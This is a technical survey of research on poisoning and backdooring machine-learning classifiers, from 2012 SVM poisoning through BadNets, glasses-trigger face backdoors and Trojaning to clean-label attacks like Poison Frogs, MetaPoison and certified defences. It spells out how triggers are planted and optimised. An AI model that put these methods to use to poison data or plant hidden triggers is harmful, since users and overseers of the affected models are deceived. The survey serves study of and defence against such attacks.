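Their first test used two overlapping classes of points in the plane, centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with 25 training points and 500 validation points each. With a linear SVM, the poisoned point moved to a corner of the square they had confined it to. They needed this limit because the damage from a point can keep growing as it moves further away. With an RBF kernel, the point stopped at a position that happened to cause the highest classification error in the area they examined.

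They then trained linear SVMs to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each SVM had only 100 training images, with another 500 for validation and about 2,000 test images per digit. In their example runs, one poisoned image, just under 1% of the training set, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each attack began with an ordinary mislabelled image, which did much less harm than the final version, so most of the damage came from the optimisation.

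The poisoned images gradually came to resemble the digit on their label, and the changes were easy to see. The bottom of a 7 labelled "1" straightened, the lower part of a 9 labelled "8" became rounder, and a 4 labelled "0" gained a ring of noise.

As Biggio and colleagues chose and added more poisoned images one at a time, the average error rose steadily. The results varied a lot between runs, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. A hundred training images is very few for this task, and one bad image would probably matter much less among thousands.

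The attacker in these experiments also knows the exact training data. Biggio and colleagues call this assumption generally unrealistic, but defend it as a way to measure the worst case and suggest that a real attacker could collect similar data instead. The attacker must also control the poisoned point's label, which the attacker on SpamBayes could not do.

The 2012 attack is an availability attack rather than a backdoor, because it has no trigger and causes errors on ordinary inputs. An owner who tested one of the poisoned digit classifiers on clean images would see accuracy fall from at least 95% to 85% or less. The attack matters for backdoors because it treated poisoning as an optimisation problem, which later attackers could adapt by changing the objective.

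### The two-level problem

Written generally, the attacker chooses a set of poisoned samples P to

maximise the loss of θ* on the validation set,

where θ* minimises the training loss on the clean data and P together

The attacker solves the outer problem, and the victim solves the inner one by training. Such bilevel optimisation problems are very hard in general because changing P changes the solution of the inner problem.

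*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) extended the approach to a broad family of models with convex training losses. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. As in the SVM attack, Mei and Zhu replaced the inner problem with its optimality conditions and followed the gradient. They also let the attacker steer training toward a particular model instead of increasing general error, and added a penalty for large changes to the data.

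In one test, the attacker altered measurements of 1,600 wines so that an SVM would rely almost entirely on alcohol content to predict quality. In another, the attacker made a spam filter ignore the word "credit". Both attacks reached their target model with smaller changes than simpler methods needed. By the paper's measure of effort, the wine attack required 370, compared with 515 for simpler methods, and the spam attack required 232, compared with 390.

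Their third example shows that the best attack depends on how changes to the data are penalised. Records of ice on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 1900 to 2000 show a downward trend of about 0.1 frozen days per year. If an attacker who wants to hide this trend in a linear regression penalises the sum of the squared changes, the best attack alters every year's figure. If the attacker penalises the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters only the last year, by a large amount. A defender who checked for extreme values might catch the second attack but miss the first.

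These gradient methods need a value that can change continuously, such as a pixel or a measurement. An attacker who can only change labels must instead choose which ones to flip. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 labels out of 100, and finding the most harmful choice by brute force would mean training a classifier for each. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* had reported a preliminary study of how well SVMs withstand such manipulation. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, formulated the search for the most harmful set of flips under a fixed budget as an optimisation problem. They derived an attack algorithm from it that significantly reduced the performance of SVMs in their experiments.

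### Changing the answer on one photograph

The optimality conditions are harder to use with neural networks, because their training losses are not convex and training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum. One way around this is to train only the last layer, as Koh and Liang (2017) did for the poisoning experiment in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The paper's main aim was to explain a model's predictions by tracing them back to the training data.

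An influence function estimates how the model would change if one training sample counted slightly more. For a training sample z and a test sample t, the influence on the test loss is

influence = −∇L(t) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(t) are the gradients of the loss on z and on t with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It accounts for the rest of the training data, whose loss rises faster when the parameters move in some directions than in others. A negative influence means that giving z more weight would reduce the loss on t.

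Differentiating once more, with respect to the pixels of a training image z, shows how to change the image to increase the loss on a chosen test image. Koh and Liang point out that this is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 attack on SVMs. They tried it on a classifier that separated dogs from fish, which they built by training only the last layer of Inception v3, a large pretrained image network, on 900 images of each.

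The classifier labelled 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 57% of these, Koh and Liang could change the answer by altering one training image and retraining. Altering two images worked for 77%, and altering ten worked for all but one of the 591. The altered images kept their original labels and looked unchanged to a person. In a separate test, altering a single training image changed the answers on 16 of 30 photographs of the first author's dog.

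These are mostly single-input attacks, and each of the 591 test images required its own altered training set. The changes were also so small that rounding the pixel values to the usual 256 levels erased them, so someone who could only upload ordinary image files could not have delivered this version of the poison.

The attack worked despite such small changes because the network amplified them. In pixels, an altered image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the features passed to the last layer, it moved by about the corresponding average distance. A defender might therefore detect the poison by inspecting the features. Koh and Liang also expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

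Influence functions also help defenders. After randomly flipping 10% of the labels in a spam dataset, Koh and Liang used influence to decide which messages a person should check first. Checking in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking at random or starting with the messages that had the highest loss.

### Poisoning a whole network

Attacking all layers requires a different calculation. With p parameters, H has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. For a small digit-recognition network with 450,000 parameters, H would have about 200 billion entries. Some methods avoid storing or inverting H, but they still assume that training has reached an accurate minimum.

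*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) dropped this assumption. The attacker trains the model for a fixed number of steps and then works backwards through them, adding up how the poisoned sample affected each one. Storing the parameters from every step could take too much memory, so the algorithm reconstructs them by undoing the training updates. If a step subtracted the gradient times the learning rate, the algorithm adds approximately the same amount back. The backward pass produces the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poisoned sample, which the attacker uses to move the sample as before.

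The method worked well on small models. In a spam-filtering test with 100 training e-mails, it raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. The error of a neural network with ten hidden units reached 25%. Poison making up less than 6% of the data almost doubled the error of a linear classifier trained on 1,000 images to recognize all ten digits.

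In another digit experiment, the attacker wanted the classifier to label 8s as 3s. The attacker relabelled a validation set of 8s as 3s and minimised the loss on it instead of maximising it. With less than 4% poison, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while other digits were affected much less. To plant a backdoor with the same formulation, the attacker would fill the validation set with triggered inputs given the target label and clean inputs given their true labels, then minimise the loss on both.

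The attack was much weaker against a deeper network. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on 1,000 clean images and ten poisoned ones, and its error barely increased. The same number of poisoned images raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for random label flips. They described the experiment as a proof of concept and suggested that deep networks may be more resilient to very small amounts of this kind of poison. The experiment measured general error, so it didn't show that deep networks would resist backdoors.

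They also tested whether poison made for one model would work on another. Poison made for one linear classifier did about as much damage to a different linear classifier as to its target, and less but still noticeable damage to the small neural network. Poison made for the neural network had much less effect on linear models. In the digit experiment, poison made for the linear classifier had no effect on the convolutional network.

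### Is the optimisation necessary?

For linear classifiers, methods that need much less computation can do similar damage. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) placed the poison where one class is most concentrated and gave it the other class's label. Their attacker never retrains the victim's model and needs only data similar to its training data. To speed up the search further, they built each poisoned image by mixing a few real ones. For handwritten digits, they needed to choose only about 15 mixing weights instead of 784 pixel values.

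This is almost the opposite of the solution to the two-level problem, which in a two-dimensional example put the poisoned point in a far corner, away from most of the data. Yet in tests on digits and small photographs, the simple method reduced accuracy about as much as the optimised attacks, and sometimes more when the victim's model was only weakly regularised (a large C, in the case of an SVM).

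It was also much faster. Generating 100 poisoned digits against an SVM took about 11 seconds instead of roughly two minutes. Generating 75 poisoned photographs against a logistic regression classifier, for one pair of classes, took 9 seconds instead of almost five hours. Both attacks were large, with poison making up 20% of the training set.

The finding covers availability attacks on linear models. Changing a particular answer without disturbing the others is more delicate, and later attacks on deep networks again used the two-level problem, with faster approximations such as gradient matching.

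### Bounds on every possible attack

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) therefore calculates approximate upper bounds on the damage any attack could do against a given defence. It assumes a defender who discards outliers and then trains an SVM or another classifier with a convex loss. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and can add points but not change existing ones.

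Losses are never negative, so a model's total loss on the clean data can't be greater than its total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Training finds the model for which this combined loss is lowest. Any other model θ therefore provides an upper bound:

bound = (average loss of θ on clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any point that passes the filter)

Here ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. To find a low bound, the algorithm repeatedly finds the point that is worst for the current θ and then adjusts θ to reduce the loss. The points it finds also form a real attack. If this attack does almost as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is close to the most damage any attack can do.

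This bound applies approximately to errors on new data, provided that the training set is large enough for training and test losses to be similar and the filter does not remove clean points that strongly affect the model.

They first considered an idealised defender who knows the true centre of each class and discards points too far from it. With 13,007 training images of 1s and 7s, the certified limit on test error was 7% even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. For the dog and fish images, represented by their Inception features, the limit was 10%. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4% on either dataset.

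One of those attacks followed the gradient, like the 2012 attack, and seemed to get stuck at suboptimal positions. Mei and Zhu had claimed that their version of the SVM attack was convex, which would have ruled this out, but they told Steinhardt and colleagues that the claim was incorrect.

Text was much easier to attack. Adding 750 poisoned reviews (equal to 3% of the clean data) to 25,000 IMDB film reviews raised a sentiment classifier's error from 12% to 23%, even though the defender knew the true class centres. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to sentiment, so the attacker had plenty of ways to construct harmful reviews that didn't look like outliers.

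Real defenders have to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. With up to 5% poison, the image classifiers were still safe. At 30%, the attacker could shift the estimated centres enough to get far more harmful points past the filter. The error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and to 22% on the dogs and fish. *ANTIDOTE* had used medians against a similar problem in traffic monitors. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) further studied attacks that get past such filters.

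The bounds require a convex loss, so they don't extend to neural networks. They also limit only the average loss on clean inputs, so an SVM can stay well within its certified limit and still contain a backdoor. According to a 2025 proof, one poisoned sample can be enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier trained with the hinge loss.

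## 2017: backdoors in deep image classifiers

Earlier poisoning attacks on support vector machines and small networks either raised a model's error or changed its answers on chosen inputs. In 2017, two groups trained deep image classifiers to respond to a trigger. Gu and colleagues studied attacks by a contractor who runs the whole training, and Chen and colleagues studied attacks by an insider who can only slip images into the training set.

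Many people were using such contractors by then. Training a large image network could take weeks on many graphics processors (GPUs), and Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sold training as a cloud service. Two days before the 2017 deadline for NIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, Amazon's price for a machine with 16 GPUs rose to the maximum of $144 an hour. Gu and colleagues took this as a sign that many researchers were renting machines.

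### One bright pixel

They began with MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images. Their classifier was an ordinary convolutional network that reached 99.5% accuracy when trained on unpoisoned data. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds to a particular local pattern, such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses into a label.

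The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner of the image. In the single-target attack, the contractor picks one digit and one wrong label for it, so that the network labels triggered 1s as 5s, for example. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 such pairs. In the all-to-all attack, the network labels every triggered digit as the next digit up.

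BadNets planted the backdoor by copying randomly chosen training images, adding the trigger to the copies, changing their labels, and adding them to the training set. In some cases, training converged only after the step size and batch size were changed. An attacker who only supplies data can't change those settings, so they might not get the same results.

With the single-pixel trigger, none of the 90 attacks raised the error on clean images by more than 0.17 percentage points, and some lowered it slightly. The least successful attack failed to produce the attacker's label on 0.09% of triggered images. The all-to-all attack is harder because the attacker's label depends on the digit, so the network has to recognise both the digit and the trigger. The network still gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered images, and its error on clean images stayed at about 0.5%.

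The single-target figures cover only triggered images of the digit under attack, so they are narrower than a full attack success rate.

These attacks used many poisoned images. Gu and colleagues varied the share of triggered images in the training set and found that a larger share made the backdoor more reliable but also raised the error on clean images. The attack still worked at 10%, which is about 6,000 images in a set of this size.

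Some first-layer filters in the poisoned networks seemed to respond only to the trigger. The customer's architecture had enough capacity for both a digit classifier and a trigger detector, so the contractor did not need to add anything to it.

### Stop signs that read as speed limits

The second target was a detector for US traffic signs. It used Faster R-CNN, a network that proposes regions of a photograph that might contain an object and then classifies each region. The dataset had 8,612 images, and the network classified signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs.

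Gu and colleagues used three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They pasted the trigger onto the training images digitally and scaled it to the size of the sign, but they couldn't match the angle of the sign because the dataset did not record it. In the main attack, triggered stop signs received the label "speed limit". The accuracy figures, in per cent, were:

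| Test signs | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| All clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of stop signs bearing the trigger. Gu and colleagues describe the average accuracy on clean signs as comparable to that of the network trained without a backdoor, which is fair for the yellow square and the flower but somewhat overstates the accuracy for the bomb.

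But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell with every trigger, including by 12 points with the bomb. The average barely changed because it appears to weight each class by its number of signs, and the numbers in the table fit a test set in which just over a fifth of the signs are speed limits. Better results on warning signs also offset some of the loss.

A customer who checked accuracy on each class, and not just overall, might therefore have become suspicious of the bomb network. But they would need to know what accuracy to expect on speed-limit signs, and a customer who outsources training usually has no clean network for comparison.

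In a second attack, the backdoor made the network give any triggered sign a random wrong label. With the yellow square as the trigger, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. The network without the backdoor scored 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with the same sticker, so the sticker alone lowered accuracy by about 8 points and the backdoor caused the rest of the drop. The backdoor also lowered accuracy on clean signs by 3.6 points, to 86.4%.

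Gu and colleagues also tested the attack outside the dataset by sticking a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographing it. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often it would work from a moving car. Researchers studied physical triggers again in later years.

### Backdoor neurons and Swedish signs

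In the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found no first-layer filters that responded only to the trigger. They suggest that this is partly because the stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build its detector over several layers. But in the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger had no visible effect on the other neurons. Later defenders tried to remove backdoors by pruning such neurons.

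The backdoor neurons also matter for transfer learning, in which a user downloads a trained network and adapts it to a new task. A common method keeps the convolutional layers, because they detect generally useful shapes, and retrains only the fully connected layers at the end. Gu and colleagues replaced the last three layers of a poisoned network for US signs and trained the new layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes.

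The Swedish network built from the poisoned US network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A Swedish network built from an unpoisoned US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered the first network's score by 13.3 points and the second's by 2.5.

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The trigger made errors more frequent, but the network still classified most triggered signs correctly. The attacker could no longer choose the label, because replacing the final layers had removed the old labels.

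A plausible explanation for both the survival and the weakness is that the backdoor neurons are mostly inactive during retraining, because the clean Swedish photographs contain no triggers. Training adjusts a connection only when the neuron feeding it is active, so the new connections from these neurons would stay close to their random starting values. When a trigger appears, the neurons would activate and send an essentially random disturbance into the final layers. This sometimes changes the answer, but not towards any particular label.

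If so, a larger disturbance should do more damage. Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the backdoor neurons by a factor k before releasing the US network, then repeated the transfer:

| k | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs (%) | Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 |

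The abstract of *BadNets* gives an average drop in accuracy of 25% when the trigger is present, a figure from the amplified version. With k = 20, accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network's 70.2%. Without amplification, the gap was 8.6 points.

Amplification also reduced accuracy on clean signs, so the backdoor neurons can't have been completely inactive without the trigger. Gu and colleagues reported a drop of 3% for k = 20, but their tables show a drop of 4.4 points from the honest network and 6.6 from the poisoned network before amplification. A user could have noticed a drop of that size by comparing the network with an honestly trained version, but few users would have one.

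The test was also small, with three classes in the original task and five in the new one. In *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019) criticised existing work on outsourced training and transfer for using small datasets and only a few fixed target classes. They proposed a more powerful attack in which the target is not fixed.

Downloading a poisoned network by accident would have been easy. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pretrained networks, which anyone could edit like a wiki. Many entries listed a hash, a short code computed from the file that lets users check whether it has changed. But 22 entries had none, and the hash for one well-known model did not match the file. None of that model's 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. The cause was probably an innocent update, but a malicious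 change might have gone unnoticed too. Gu and colleagues recommended that such collections require digital signatures.

### An insider who only adds photographs

Chen and colleagues assumed an insider with much less control than a contractor has. The insider adds a few mislabelled photographs to the training set of a face recognition system but can't see the other images in it.

The photographs came from a public collection of YouTube video frames. After removing people with fewer than 100 images, Chen and colleagues had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They set some images aside for making poisoned examples and for testing. They mainly attacked DeepID, a nine-layer network that they trained from scratch. Without poisoned data, its accuracy was 97.83%.

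In the simplest attack, the trigger is an entire photograph. The attacker takes one picture of a face, makes five copies, shifts every pixel value in each copy by a random amount of up to 5 (on a scale of 0 to 255), and labels all five as someone else. In all ten trials, each with a different photograph, the trained network gave the false label to the original picture and to 20 new noisy copies. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

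The backdoor used only five poisoned images in roughly 600,000, but it is very narrow. The test images were almost identical to the poisoned ones, so the experiment shows that the network memorised one photograph, not that it would misidentify the same person in a new pose or under different lighting. This is close to a single-input attack that tolerates a little noise.

A more useful trigger works on any face. One method blends a pattern k into a face x at a strength α between 0 and 1:

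blended image = α × k + (1 − α) × x

If a pixel has the value 100 in the face and 250 in the pattern, blending at α = 0.2 gives 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 100 = 130. At α = 0.02, no pixel changes by more than about 5 levels. The attacker can use a faint blend in the training images, where someone might notice the pattern, and a stronger blend later to activate the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random noise as triggers. With 115 poisoned images at a blend strength of α = 0.02, the cartoon succeeded on 83% of faces when blended at 0.2 in the test, but on only 37% at 0.1. The random pattern needed a stronger blend but was harder to see at the same strength. With 115 poisoned images blended at 0.2, it succeeded on 97% of faces at a test strength of 0.5.

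Nobody can blend a cartoon into their own face in front of a camera, so the second method uses an accessory. The attacker pastes a pair of glasses onto the face digitally:

new pixel = glasses pixel where the glasses cover the face, and face pixel everywhere else

With 57 poisoned images, the success rate for medium-sized purple sunglasses was over 90%. A third method pastes faint glasses onto the training images, at α = 0.2, and uses solid ones in the test. With 57 images, its success rate was also over 90% for the purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% for a large pair of black-framed glasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses worked better because they covered more of the face. With 577 poisoned images, the success rate was over 90% for every pair they tried.

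Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98% in the glasses experiments. It fell more noticeably in only one of the blending tests, to 95.59%, when 1,154 images carried the faintest cartoon.

Chen and colleagues also ran their wrong-key test, with different glasses on the test faces or a different blended pattern. The network never returned the target label, even when they dropped the 85% confidence requirement. The network had therefore not simply learned to give the target label to anyone in glasses, which would have made the backdoor easy to discover by accident. A very similar pair of glasses might still work.

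### Real glasses and a pretrained network

For the physical test, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends wearing real black sunglasses and real red-framed reading glasses, taking each person from five angles in each pair, for 50 pictures in total. Poisoning with digitally edited images alone was not enough this time, so they added real photographs. To test one person, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses, plus up to 180 digitally edited images.

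The results varied widely from person to person. With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached a 100% success rate after 40 poisoned images, but the others stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well. After 80 poisoned images, each person's success rate was at least 20%, meaning that at least one of five test photographs worked. Chen and colleagues argue that this is still dangerous, since an intruder can try several angles. Solid glasses in the edited training images generally worked better than faint ones. The exact percentages don't mean much, though, because the tests used so few people and photographs.

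They also attacked a system that was mostly trained on clean data. VGG-Face is a 38-layer network that other researchers had already trained on 2.6 million photographs of celebrities. Chen and colleagues kept the first 37 layers and trained only the last one on the poisoned set. The table shows some of the success rates, with the number of poisoned images in brackets:

| Trigger | DeepID, trained from scratch | VGG-Face, last layer only |
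|---|---|---|
| One photograph with noise | 100% (5) | 100% (5) |
| Blended cartoon | 95.7% (230) | 92.7% (1,154) |
| Blended random pattern | 97.4% (115) | 99.9% (11) |
| Solid purple sunglasses | Over 90% (57) | 93.1% (230) |
| Purple sunglasses, faint in training | Over 90% (57) | 95.1% (1,154) |

Pretraining on clean data meant that most triggers required more poisoned examples, but the random pattern required only about a tenth as many. Only the last layer is trained on the poisoned data, so it can learn a trigger only if the features from the first 37 layers already respond to it. Random noise looks nothing like a face, so it probably produces unusual features that the last layer can easily detect. Faint sunglasses change the features much less. With real glasses, the pretrained network was no safer overall than DeepID.

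Two other defences also failed. Counting the images under each label didn't expose the target, because some people had far more images than others to begin with. In tests with the single-photograph trigger and the faint glasses, removing the 5% of training images furthest from the average image left all of the poison in place.

### How small is 57?

The 57 poisoned images are only roughly 0.01% of the total of about 600,000, but they are a much larger share of the images labeled as the target. The 1,283 people have about 470 images each on average, so 57 is around 12% of an average person's total. If the target had only 100 images, the poisoned ones would make up more than a third of all the images under their name.

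Each pass through the training data also used only 90 images per person, or 115,470 in total. If Chen and colleagues selected poisoned images in the same way as the others, about 10 of an average target's 90 images in each pass were poisoned. Over the 450 passes in the full training run, the network would have trained on poisoned images more than 4,000 times.

The real share may have been higher still. The experiments used 57, 115, 577 and 1,154 poisoned examples, almost exactly 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of the 115,470 examples in one pass. Chen and colleagues may have chosen the counts as percentages of a pass and included all of the poison in every pass. If so, the poisoning rate with 57 examples was 0.05%, about five times the rate calculated from the size of the pool.

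The pool is also less varied than its size implies. Its images are frames from at most 3,425 videos, and neighbouring frames can be nearly identical. A set of 600,000 separate photographs would give the network many more distinct examples to learn from, and this experiment doesn't show whether 57 would still be enough.

This affects how easily someone could find the poisoned files, but it doesn't make the attack harder to carry out, because an insider still has to add only 57 of them. A reviewer who spot-checked the whole collection would almost certainly miss them, but one who opened the folder of an average target would see a stranger's face in about one image in nine. Blending the glasses in faintly would not prevent this, because it hides the trigger but not the wrong face.

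Comparing the 57 poisoned faces with the 6,000 poisoned digits shows that an attacker can plant a working backdoor without controlling the training or poisoning a tenth of the data. The difference is weak evidence of which task is easier to poison, because Gu and colleagues had no need to limit the number of poisoned images and their task had ten classes instead of 1,283.

### Changing a finished model

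Some attackers have neither the training data nor a way to add to it, but can download a finished network, alter it and publish the altered version. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, showed how to plant a backdoor in this way:

1. Choose the shape and position of the trigger, such as the outline of a logo, and pick a neuron inside the network with strong connections to the previous layer.
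2. Adjust the pixels inside the outline until they excite that neuron as much as possible. In one example its value rose from 0 to 107.
3. Make a substitute for the missing training data. For each label, start from an average face and adjust it until the network assigns that label with high confidence. The result usually looks nothing like the real person.
4. Retrain the later layers on these images, with their own labels when the trigger is absent and the target label when it is present.

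The attacker chooses the trigger's shape but has to compute its contents. Liu and colleagues found that an arbitrary logo worked badly because it affected many neurons slightly but none strongly. The trigger resembles an adversarial pattern in that its contents are computed, but the attacker also changes the model to respond to it.

On VGG-Face, the attack reduced accuracy on the original data by 2.6 points, to 75.4%. The altered network gave the target label to 95.5% of triggered images from the original data and to every triggered face from an outside collection. The method also worked on networks for speech, age, sentence sentiment and simulated driving. The reported timings for the face network add up to more than three and a half days on a laptop, although Liu and colleagues write that the attack takes less than a day. The attack is still far less work than training such a network from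 scratch.

This kind of backdoor can also persist when the network is retrained for a new task. Liu and colleagues adapted a backdoored age classifier to recognise gender by retraining its last two layers. It then scored 76.2% on clean faces and 56.0% on triggered ones, not much better than guessing between two answers. A network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, scored 76.7% on clean faces and 74.8% on triggered ones.

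More thorough retraining can remove a backdoor, however. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, added 864 images of the printed digit 4 to 60,000 handwritten digits and gave them a label of the attacker's choice. The trigger was the printed style of the digit rather than a mark added to the image. On average, 99.2% of new printed 4s received the attacker's label, and accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.77%, compared with 97.97% without poison. They then continued training the network on 12,000 clean handwritten digits. The attack's success rate fell to 5.9%, and clean accuracy fell by about 2 points. In the Swedish network, the poisoned convolutional layers had stayed fixed, whereas this retraining could change the weights that held the backdoor. The backdoor was probably also easier to remove than one triggered by a yellow sticker, because printed 4s resemble handwritten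 ones, so each clean 4 in the retraining set would also have trained the network to label printed 4s correctly.

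## 2018 to 2022: poisoned images with correct labels

Dirty-label attacks leave visibly mislabelled images in the training set, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit", and a defender may not need to check many images to find one. Tsipras and colleagues poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 in the usual dirty-label way. They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images and sorted the training set by that classifier's loss, so that the images whose labels fitted worst came first. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, and a person could look through 300 such small images in a few minutes.

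Between 2018 and 2022, researchers tried to make poisoned images that would pass inspection because every label was correct. This clean-label poison also suits an attacker who can't set labels, such as someone who posts pictures online and waits for a data-collection program to download them. Some researchers built attacks on a single input, and others built backdoors.

The backdoor researchers borrowed heavily from work on single-input attacks, but the success rates measure different things. A single-input attack with a 60% success rate changed the classifier's answer on 60 out of 100 chosen photographs, with new poison and a new training run for each photograph. A backdoor with the same rate works on 60% of triggered images after a single poisoning of the training set.

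### Frogs that resemble an aeroplane

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made a classifier label a chosen aeroplane as a frog by adding pictures of frogs to its training set. Their method works in feature space, the internal representation that a network computes before its last layer. Write φ(x) for the features of an image x, t for the chosen photograph of an aeroplane, and b for an ordinary picture of a frog. The attacker looks for the image x that minimises

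‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β × ‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the image's features towards those of the aeroplane, and the second keeps its pixels close to the frog. A larger β makes the result look more like a frog. The algorithm starts from b and alternates between changing the pixels to reduce the first term and moving them part of the way back towards b.

A person would label the poisoned image "frog", but its features are almost the same as the aeroplane's. The network's last layer divides feature space with a flat boundary. When the victim retrains that layer, the boundary has to move to put the poisoned image on the frog side, which puts the aeroplane there too. The aeroplane isn't in the training data, so training doesn't correct the error. This method became known as feature collision.

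Shafahi and colleagues first tested their attack on the dog and fish classifier that Koh and Liang had attacked with influence functions. Only the classifier's last layer was trained. A single poisoned image changed the answer in all 1,099 trials, each with a different test photograph, compared with 57% for Koh and Liang's attack with one altered image. The network gave the wrong answer with a median confidence of 99.6%, and its overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The attack still succeeded every time when each pixel value could change by at most 2 on the scale from 0 to 255.

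The attack's 100% success rate is partly due to the last layer having 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% is not generally achievable. The attacker doesn't need to see the training data but must have the victim's exact feature extractor, which is a realistic assumption when the victim has downloaded a well-known network.

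When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a small, pretrained CIFAR-10 network, one poisoned image was not enough for the attack to succeed. Retraining corrected the imperfections in the early layers that the collision exploits, so the poisoned frog's features moved back among those of other frogs. The aeroplane's features stayed among those of other aeroplanes, and the final decision boundary hardly moved.

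To keep the poisoned images and the chosen photograph together, they blended a faint copy of the photograph into each poisoned image, at up to 30% opacity. They made 50 poisoned images from 50 different originals, so that it would be harder for the network to learn features that separated the photograph from all of them. With these 50 images, or 0.1% of the training set, the attack made the network label a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. When the aim was to have aeroplanes labelled as frogs, the attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes and on 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the network had been least sure about. Without the optimisation, the faint copy or the variety of originals, the attack no longer worked reliably.

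The watermark makes the claim of clean labels more doubtful. Shafahi and colleagues found that a watermark at 30% opacity was hard to notice in some images, but Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the attack and published an example in which it had made a cat unrecognisable.

### Surrounding the photograph

Feature collision depends on the attacker knowing the victim's network, because two images that coincide in one network's feature space may be far apart in another's. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, aimed at victims whose network the attacker doesn't know. Their attack, called Convex Polytope, uses several poisoned images to surround the photograph instead of placing one on top of it. It looks for poisoned images x₁ to x_k such that

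φ(t) ≈ c₁φ(x₁) + … + c_kφ(x_k)

where no c is negative and they add up to 1. The photograph's features are then a weighted average of the poisoned ones. A flat boundary that puts all of the poisoned images on the frog side must also put every weighted average of them there, so fitting the poison forces the wrong answer on the photograph.

This goal is met even when the photograph is just inside the edge of the surrounded region, so a different network may place it outside. Suppose there is only one feature, and the poisoned images have the values 2 and 6. A photograph at 2.1 is inside, but another network might place it at 1.9, which is outside. A photograph at 4 would stay inside despite a much larger shift. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) therefore places the photograph near the centre of the poisoned images. Its success rate was about 50% higher than Convex Polytope's against some victims,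 and it avoided that method's very slow optimisation.

The polytope attacks were designed for victims who start from a pretrained network. A victim who trains from scratch starts with random weights, so the feature space in which the attacker arranged the poison doesn't exist yet. *MetaPoison* (2020) returned to the two-level problem, in which the attacker chooses poison by taking into account how the victim will train on it. Muñoz-González and colleagues had tackled this problem by following the whole training run backwards, with little success against a deeper network. *MetaPoison* approximates it by looking only a few training steps ahead, from networks at different stages of training. It was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch, and it also worked on models trained by Google's Cloud AutoML service.

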